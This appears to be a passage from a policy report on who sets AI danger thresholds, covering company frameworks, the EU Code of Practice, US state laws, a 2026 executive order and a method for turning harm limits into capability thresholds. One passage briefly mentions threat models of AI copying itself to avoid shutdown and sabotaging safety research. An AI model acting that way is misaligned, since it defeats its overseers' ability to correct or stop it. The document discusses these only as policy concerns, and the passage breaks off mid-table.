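Companies depend on governments to describe the danger from nuclear weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked dangers to its research topics, explaining that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic gave a similar reason for working with the government, saying that assessing these risks was "challenging for a private company acting alone" in a statement quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

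Anthropic's partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. By August 2025 the two had been working together for more than a year on ways to use Anthropic's model Claude safely in top-secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). They then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

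The NNSA identified the nuclear risks that Anthropic's classifier should look for. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, the developers started from the agency's list of nuclear risk indicators and wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Anthropic used the classifier on real Claude conversations and planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar protections with the agency.

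Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. The test used about 300 prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 93% to 98%, and real users may write quite differently. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms. Almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate could mean that most flagged conversations were innocent.

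The collaboration with the state gave Anthropic a way to recognise suspicious nuclear questions, which is a safeguard rather than a capability threshold. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the October 2024 version of the company's policy as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version, 3.4, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, so it does not specify how much nuclear ability in a model would be too much.

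### The case against the shared list

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object to the whole approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced established safety engineering with evaluations of general capabilities, and that governments have followed.

Their argument starts from how engineers treat nuclear power or aircraft. Society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a founder of risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should only measure the risk. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within the limit in the setting where it is used. At the highest of four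 standard safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a capability evaluation has no limit that the public has agreed to, and that it examines a model in general rather than for a particular use. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific vehicle design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. A model could show no dangerous knowledge of weapons and still be far too unreliable to help choose military targets. Their main example is Task Force Lima, a group in the US Defense Department that assessed models by capability although it could have used established military standards.

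This argument is stronger for military procurement than for UK AISI's tests. Safety engineers assess whether a system will fail at its job. In the biological threat model, the system works properly and the harm comes from the person using it, so a low failure rate would not be reassuring. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety methods to capability evaluations can be constructive, and they mention UK AISI only briefly, as a body that took a similar approach. They do not show that British officials gave up an existing safety requirement because a model had done well in a capability test. Their point about who decides is harder to answer, because OpenAI's limit of thousands of deaths determined which dangers it would track, and no legislature chose that limit.

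The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has criticised evaluations from the standpoint of ordinary harms. For *Under the radar?* (2024), its researchers interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities, evaluation firms and civil society, and concluded that evaluations seemed to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the public or regulators, and that the communities affected by AI had little part in designing them.

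The interviews suggest how testers could end up with a narrow list of dangers without anyone intending it. One expert said that testers have some idea what to look for when the danger is weapons development, but that a harmful answer is harder to define when it is discrimination. Testers with limited time will tend to choose the danger they can define. Another interviewee said that clients asked for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, because they believed regulators cared about it. Some interviewees thought that certain benchmarks had become standard for incidental reasons, such as their use by large developers. Companies and officials may each have taken the other's choices as evidence of what was important.

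The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) adds that companies have commercial reasons to test for performance and for problems that would damage their reputation. It proposes that UK AISI join sector regulators in testing particular products where people use them, and gives fraud with cloned voices as an example of a harm already occurring. OpenAI's conditions would exclude most such fraud, because each loss is small and banks can often repay it. Even a scheme that took $2,000 from each of ten million people would cost $20 billion, well below OpenAI's minimum of hundreds of billions. OpenAI does address less severe harms elsewhere in its safety work, but sets no thresholds for them.

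There is some evidence that government lists also became narrower. Early drafts of the EU Code named infringement of fundamental rights as a risk, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes, but the final version leaves it to the wider search. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were deciding what the institute was for, and their decision would have excluded much of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted even if no one had read a company's framework.

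### Whether the overlap came from copying

Defenders of the government lists can reply that security agencies worried about these dangers long before AI companies did. Governments agreed on a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and were dealing with computer intrusions well before the first language model. Even Khlaaf and Myers West write that concerns about the misuse of new technology "are not novel", and mention nuclear proliferation and cybercrime as examples. An official who had never seen a safety framework would probably still have put biological weapons and cyberattacks at the top of a list, so their presence on both government and company lists is weak evidence that governments copied the companies.

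OpenAI used a US government agency's classification to define one of its own danger thresholds. Its higher biological threshold concerns new agents comparable to those in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. The NNSA's list of indicators is a more recent example of a company using a government agency's work to define a danger.

The reply is much weaker for loss of control. Security agencies had no long-standing programme on software that copies itself to avoid being shut down, or on models that sabotage safety research. Those ideas came from AI researchers, many of them at the companies or at non-profits that worked with the companies, such as METR. UK AISI took up the subject in its first months. A shared history of worrying about germ warfare also would not explain a government test that used OpenAI's five stages, or one that measured a novice against the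 tools available in 2021.

The complaint about everyday harms still applies even if government testers choose which dangers to test for independently of AI companies. A security agency and an AI company can separately choose the same dangers and both leave out discrimination and fraud, because neither handles complaints from people who lose a job or their savings. Financial and equality regulators do handle those complaints, and they could tell a testing institute which failures they see most often.

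## Laws that let developers set the threshold

Every provider that follows the EU Code of Practice must assess the same four risks, but each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. Laws in California, New York and Illinois also leave that decision to the developer. A company's threshold can therefore become legally binding even though no official chose it. It then matters whether outsiders can challenge the threshold or only check that the company keeps to it.

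### How a provider sets its own limit under the EU Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter divides the decision about acceptable risk into steps, and the provider carries out nearly all of them.

The provider first identifies the risks its model poses and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. For each risk it defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable". They must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model", so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one. The provider may also define tiers using estimates of risk or of what the model tends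 to do, but only capabilities are required. The tiers have the same form as the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks.

The provider's framework must also justify the tiers by explaining how the provider will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. The framework also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The provider adds a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the testers fail to bring out its full ability, or someone gets around the safeguards.

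In the hospital example, whether a model reaches a risk tier depends heavily on where the provider sets the threshold. Suppose a provider's cyber tier begins where a model reaches the records server in at least half of its runs. A model that succeeds in 3 of 20 runs is below the tier, even after allowing for sampling error, because its true success rate is probably no higher than 38%. If the tier began at 30%, the same allowance would put the model in the tier. Both thresholds are measurable, and the Code sets no figure that would determine which is right.

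The Code is more demanding about testing. Evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the provider must put as much effort into elicitation as the attackers in its scenarios could. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a model that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early and could not find anyone qualified. These evaluators measure what the model can do but have no role in approving the tier.

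Under Measure 4.2, the provider will "only proceed" if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The measure does not specify who determines this, but Measure 4.1 assigns the decision to the provider. If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, withhold or restrict the model where necessary, and then repeat the assessment.

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Measure 7.2 also requires the report to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes the test results, an explanation of how the provider scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples.

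This timetable gives officials little opportunity to object before a release. A provider may confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it releases the model, and then has five business days to send the Office an unredacted copy, so officials could have about a week to read it. The Model Report is due by the day of release, but a provider that the Office considers in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late. Until then, an interim report must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results, so the Office may not see those results until three weeks after the release.

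### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

The Code has no step at which the Office approves a threshold. But following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, so the Office can find that a provider completed every step and still failed to control the risk. The Office could also object to a threshold under the Code itself, which requires tiers to be "appropriate". The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. For example, a cyber tier that began only when a model could shut down a continent's electricity would be measurable but would hardly meet that definition.

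The Commission can demand access to a model, request information and recall models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official who thinks a tier is too high could ask for the reasoning behind it, have the model tested, and ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The possible fine gives the provider a reason to cooperate. Of the regimes discussed here, this is the only one in which a public body can clearly dispute the threshold itself. To do so, the Commission would have to show that the provider's justification is inadequate, which is harder than showing that the provider exceeded a fixed number.

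The Office would also need enough staff. The Code's drafters assumed that the rules on systemic risk would cover between 5 and 15 providers. With at least four risks each, that makes 20 to 60 sets of tiers, each with its own justification. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote that the existing staff were exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

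Providers can get help writing their tiers. METR (2025) released a template framework that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies. An apparently older version of the template included a sample tier for models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, with a note that developers could change the wording and that the Code did not prescribe it. If several providers submit similar tiers, they may have used the same template, so the Office should not take the similarity as evidence that each of them worked out the right level independently.

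### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis said SB 53 was much narrower and took a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

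California's process is shorter than the European one. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the framework must disclose how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer must then follow the framework it published. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

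The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the developer's own framework. But the law has no procedure for ruling that the framework itself is too weak.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works similarly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says all three states' laws require developers to adopt and publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. New York doesn't require an audit, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that its law also bars private lawsuits. A resident who thought a threshold reckless could complain to the state but could not sue the developer under the Act.

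Illinois added an audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay an independent third party to audit it every year. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", which lets the company choose the threshold.

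Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's framework requirements. An auditor could report that a company had published no threshold, or had published one and ignored it, but would have no obvious standard for concluding that the threshold the company chose was too high.

Even this limited audit drew objections in the legislature. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said that nothing in an early version would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as the auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Later amendments clarified who could conduct the audit and what it should include, and Curran signed on as a co-sponsor. TechNet, a technology industry group, still complained that private auditors would have to make highly subjective determinations. That complaint has some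 merit, because an auditor working from a vague framework has to decide what it means before deciding whether the company followed it. A clear threshold set by the state would reduce the subjectivity, but the industry might object to that even more.

The voluntary White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 also provides for auditors. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. No court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls would ordinarily check whether a company follows its own procedures, so the accord seems to let companies keep setting their own thresholds.

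| Regime | Legal force | Who sets the threshold | What an outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Provider | Evaluators test the model; the AI Office can also dispute the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Developer | The state checks compliance with the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Developer | The state checks compliance |
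| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding; framework and audits from January 2028 | Developer | An auditor and the state check compliance |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Company | An auditor checks internal controls |

### Cyber thresholds compared

A law that enforces each company's own threshold will treat similar models differently if the thresholds differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out three companies' cyber thresholds side by side. The table paraphrases them. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

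| Company and version | Level | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal |
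| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | One level | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | None | The policy described worrying abilities, such as automating sophisticated destructive attacks, but deferred the threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | None | The policy no longer had a cyber category |

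OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level concern roughly the same harm, but a model can reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. This is because OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result, which also depends on the attackers and on who can use the model.

Suppose a model can take over a hospital's network from start to finish without help, and the network counts as reasonably well defended. The model meets OpenAI's definition of High because it has automated a whole attack. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires estimating the additional harm. If gangs attempt 1,000 such attacks a year, the model raises their chance of success by three percentage points, and each success costs $2 million, the extra harm is about $60 million a year. With 100,000 attempts, it would be $6 billion. Google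 DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", but it could plausibly call the larger sum severe and the smaller one not, even though the model and its test score are the same in both cases.

OpenAI can apply its threshold after testing the model, but may restrict a model that would add little harm. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what the public presumably cares about, but an outside tester cannot apply it with a practice network alone. A company that wanted to release a model could also choose low estimates of the number of attacks and the damage. Under the EU Code, Google DeepMind would probably have to specify the capabilities behind its threshold, because a provider may add risk estimates to a tier but may not omit the capabilities.

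Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. Anterola and colleagues worry that such differences could start a race to the bottom, because a company with a weak or unverifiable threshold can claim much the same safety commitments as its competitors while releasing models faster.

### Rewriting the framework

If a law punishes a company for breaking its own rules, the company can avoid punishment by changing the rules. Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 is a relevant case. Version 2.2 said that advanced cyber abilities could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without specifying either. Anthropic continued to evaluate models for cyber abilities, but under the policy no result would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards. Version 3.4 did not include a cyber threshold either.

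Anthropic had never set a threshold here, so it would be unfair to describe this as raising one that a model was about to reach. Anthropic dropped a public commitment to think about an open question. Version 2.2 would have given an enforcement official very little to enforce.

The effect of such a revision depends on the law. The EU Code requires providers to define tiers for four named risks, including cyber offence, so a signatory that removed cyberattacks from its European framework would plainly not be following the Code. If it tried raising the tier instead, other duties would apply. Measure 1.3 requires a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", and the Office receives the new text, unredacted, within five business days. The provider must also reassess whether its framework is adequate at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that it is not.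 An official could compare the old and new tiers and ask what the provider had since learned that justified the change.

Companies have more freedom under American state laws. Illinois will require developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has the same rule. If the Responsible Scaling Policy were Anthropic's legal framework in California, dropping the cyber category would probably count as a material change. Anthropic would have to publish its reasons but would not need permission, and it could release a model under the new rules up to a month before publishing them.

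A danger missing from Anthropic's policy may still appear in the separate documents the company plans to write to meet legal requirements. The states also define catastrophic risk themselves (in California and New York, by a number of casualties or an amount of damage), so a developer cannot escape its duties by adopting a narrower definition. Editing a policy later should not excuse a company that had already broken the earlier version.

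A complete ban on revisions would cause problems, because companies have to change thresholds when they discover that a test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic may have done this when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The EU Code requires providers to keep their frameworks up to date. The objection therefore only partly succeeds against the state laws, which let a developer lower its standards but require it to do so in public and give a reason. In Europe the developer also has to persuade the AI Office, if the Office has the staff and the will to argue.

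### Grading the frameworks

These laws can hold companies only to promises specific enough that a breach would be clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how specific those promises are by grading twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

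Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Few people would expect a new industry to match the practices of a much older one, so the researchers also calculated a benchmark that is easier to meet. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
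|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring risks against them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight within the company | 20% | 75% |

A company that adopted the best existing practices would still do worst at setting limits and measuring risks against them, the area these laws depend on most. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several judge their own risk against their competitors', so the whole industry could relax its standards together without any single company appearing to fall behind.

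All six researchers did the study at an organisation called SaferAI and based their criteria on a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had written with colleagues, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good practice. Another group might have chosen different weights. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked for the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. A company's score therefore depends on how well its framework is written, regardless of how careful the company is in practice. This is a serious weakness if the scores are used to measure safety. It matters less for judging how these laws will work, because an auditor or attorney general also has to start from the company's written commitments.

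Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They argued that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them. The European changelog and the states' 30-day rule both provide such a record. The researchers added that California law remains unclear on what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

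That uncertainty gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to pause when a model succeeds in half of its runs on a named test might have to pay up to $1 million if it breaks that promise. The risk of a penalty is much lower if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures" when risks become "severe." The EU Code counters this incentive by requiring measurable tiers, while California requires developers to describe how they set their thresholds but lets them choose how precise the thresholds are.

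## Thresholds that governments set themselves

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The French summit took place in February 2025. Twenty-one months later, as the Commons committee pointed out, the United Kingdom still had no definition of acceptable harm.

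Governments have published thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and an earlier American threshold was $10^{26}$. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls such a figure a screen, not a definition of risk. A developer can keep a training run just below the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with little extra computing. In June 2026 the US government told its agencies to set a threshold for a dangerous ability but to keep the test for it classified.

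### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) says such models are the reason an administration hostile to AI regulation changed course.

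*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, share the lead. NIST, whose centre already tests AI models, is only consulted.

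The order then states that the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to the level of the threshold or to the decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A partner might be a power company that wants to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the same model. The public may get the model later than the partners do. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

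Formally, this test borrows less from developers than any other government test. The President chose which danger to test for, and the order has federal agencies set the threshold, choose the method and interpret the result. But the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the scheme could leave gaps if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. A threshold that no current model reaches would have the same effect as no threshold, and the public could not tell the difference.

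### What the developers contributed

The order directs the agencies to develop the benchmark but to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", so companies were expected to help with at least the procedure.

Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan in the spring, before Trump signed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft at the time would have made the reviews mandatory. A later draft allowed the government 90 days with a model. The final order made the reviews voluntary and cut the period to 30 days. Both changes suited the developers, but the reports do not show that developers obtained them. CBS News reported that Trump said he abandoned an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

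The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in to discuss it the next day. Semafor reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen any details, and on 5 August that the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it.

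The dates suggest that the four companies were briefed on the rules rather than invited to help write them. If they had not seen the details three days after the agencies finished, they probably did not draft the document. The dates are weaker evidence about whether the companies influenced the threshold in it. A company's policy staff might not know what its engineers had told the NSA in June. Officials could also have taken a threshold from a company without meeting anyone, since OpenAI had published its definition of High cyber capability more than a year earlier. Semafor reported on 4 August that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and three of the four companies already had testing agreements with the American centre.

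*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies taking a more active role, pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. But the government may not have adopted these ideas, and ideas about contracts may have had little to do with the threshold.

Outsiders have only the order of events to go on. To show that officials copied a company's threshold, they would have to compare the two texts, and the government's is secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the NSA copied OpenAI's definition word for word or wrote its own from what its staff know about breaking into networks. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,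 said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". His remark shows that at least one developer has used the framework, but not who wrote the standard for judging Astra.

### Interventions before the framework was ready

The government intervened in releases before it had its own threshold. De Mooy lists three interventions from the eight weeks after Trump signed the order. An export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before a wider rollout. The government approved about 100 organisations for access to the restricted models, on criteria it did not publish. The Congressional Research Service describes the Anthropic case more narrowly, as a requirement to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities.

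Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so officials cannot have taken the threshold for that suspension from it. This makes the suspension the clearest case of a government acting on its own view of a danger. But the government had not published a threshold either, so Anthropic could not have known in advance which result would lead to a shutdown or what it had to change to end one.

De Mooy writes that the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Her claim seems too strong for the shutdown, since an export-control order is a legal instrument, but it fits the GPT-5.6 rollout. In that case, she notes, nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ran out. Lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker.

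Mondaq's commentary suggests that taking part in the voluntary framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. A developer that has seen a competitor lose nineteen days of business has a further reason to take part.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in conflict with it, having sued after the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview. Neither De Mooy nor the Congressional Research Service presents the shutdown as retaliation, and a model with advanced cyber capabilities would worry a neutral official too. But if the government had published a threshold, Anthropic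 could have compared its treatment with OpenAI's.

### Criticism of the framework and the case for secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the NSA's benchmark gave models too little computing time, they would all look weaker than they are. The director would then set the threshold using those low scores and judge new models by the same faulty test. The federation wants federally funded research centres to assess the standards independently.

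The NSA has no product to sell, so it lacks a developer's motive for setting the threshold too high. It may have a motive to set it too low, because it collects intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, and a lower threshold would give it early access to more of the best tools for doing so.

Another complaint is that only large companies know the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Being left out may matter little to most small companies, because Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only the leading products of American developers. It matters more to developers that plan to publish a model's weights, the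 numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a review before release is most valuable for these developers, yet they know the least about how to get one.

Companies know more about the White House accord, which is separate from the order. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The public therefore knows the deadlines for the companies' own standards, but not the threshold that the government applies to their models.

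There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and UK AISI gives much the same reason for withholding details of its tests. The NSA may also want to build test tasks from software flaws that only it knows about, and publishing those would help attackers. Semafor's columnist argued on 5 August that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on cyber offence and defence, which any government would want to keep private.

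Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* describes an episode from December 2026 in which AI companies told the NSA about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agency and the companies urged organisations to upgrade but withheld the details. Adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and publishing the method before organisations upgraded would have helped them.

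These arguments justify keeping test questions and particular findings secret, but they are weaker for the threshold itself. De Mooy points out that American export rules long stated publicly how many bits of encryption would bring a product under control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A very specific threshold could still reveal sensitive information. If it named a type of firewall that a model must defeat, foreign governments would learn which defences the NSA relies on. A threshold expressed as an amount of harm would not reveal this.

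Semafor's columnist also thought there was not yet much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If he is right, the classified threshold may rest on little science, and outside researchers cannot improve it.

### From a harm limit to a capability threshold

Legislators have already set part of a public risk threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California counts harm from a single incident. Both limits are far below OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, so the states evidently did not copy that minimum.

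However, the statutes specify only how bad an event must be, not how likely it may be. British nuclear regulation covers both. For each year that a plant operates, it treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable (cited in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to connect harm to what a model can do. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year ($N$), the chance of success ($P$) and the damage per success ($h$), then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI.

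Their example for ransomware against large companies assumes that, without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each. That comes to $100 billion. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview then adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of the added attempts succeed:

$$5{,}000 \times 0.60 \times \$4\text{ million} = \$12\text{ billion}$$

Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs to illustrate the method, and warn against using them for release decisions. Only the 60% comes from a test, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs. Criminals attacking real companies might do much better or worse. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, and using 20% in the calculation lowers the estimated extra harm to $4 billion.

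The same equation can be run backwards to produce a threshold. If a government decided to accept at most $1 billion a year of extra harm from this kind of attack, the highest acceptable success rate would be

$$P = \frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{5{,}000 \times \$4\text{ million}} = 5\%$$

A model that succeeded more often would need stronger protection. If the average attack cost $1 million, the threshold would rise to 20%. Insurers, police forces and companies could challenge the inputs with their own data, and nobody would have to publish the simulated network.

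Using the $1 billion figure this way is problematic because California's limit applies to a single incident, while the $12 billion is the total cost of about 3,000 successful attacks at $4 million each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the statutory figure only as a rough reference point. The legislature set a limit for one disaster and did not decide how much ordinary crime a model may add in a year.

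The calculation also counts only the additional attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion, for a total of $32 billion.

When the researchers add up the harm from ten kinds of attack, the yearly total is $67.9 billion for a model that completes 6 of 10 runs of the network test, $55.9 billion for one that completes 2 and $49.9 billion for one that completes none. The test result barely affects the total because most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other attacks that need little skill. By this estimate, even a model that failed every run would exceed $1 billion about fiftyfold. Either $1 billion is too low a limit for a yearly total, or a network attack is the wrong test for most of the harm. The researchers also assume that AI does not help defenders. If it prevented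 three quarters of the extra harm from low-skill attacks, the total for the strongest model would fall to $30.7 billion.

Who can use the model matters much more than its score. The table gives the estimated extra harm per year from a model like Mythos Preview, for different levels of worldwide cybercrime damage without AI. The central estimate of that damage is $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

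| How the developer releases the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
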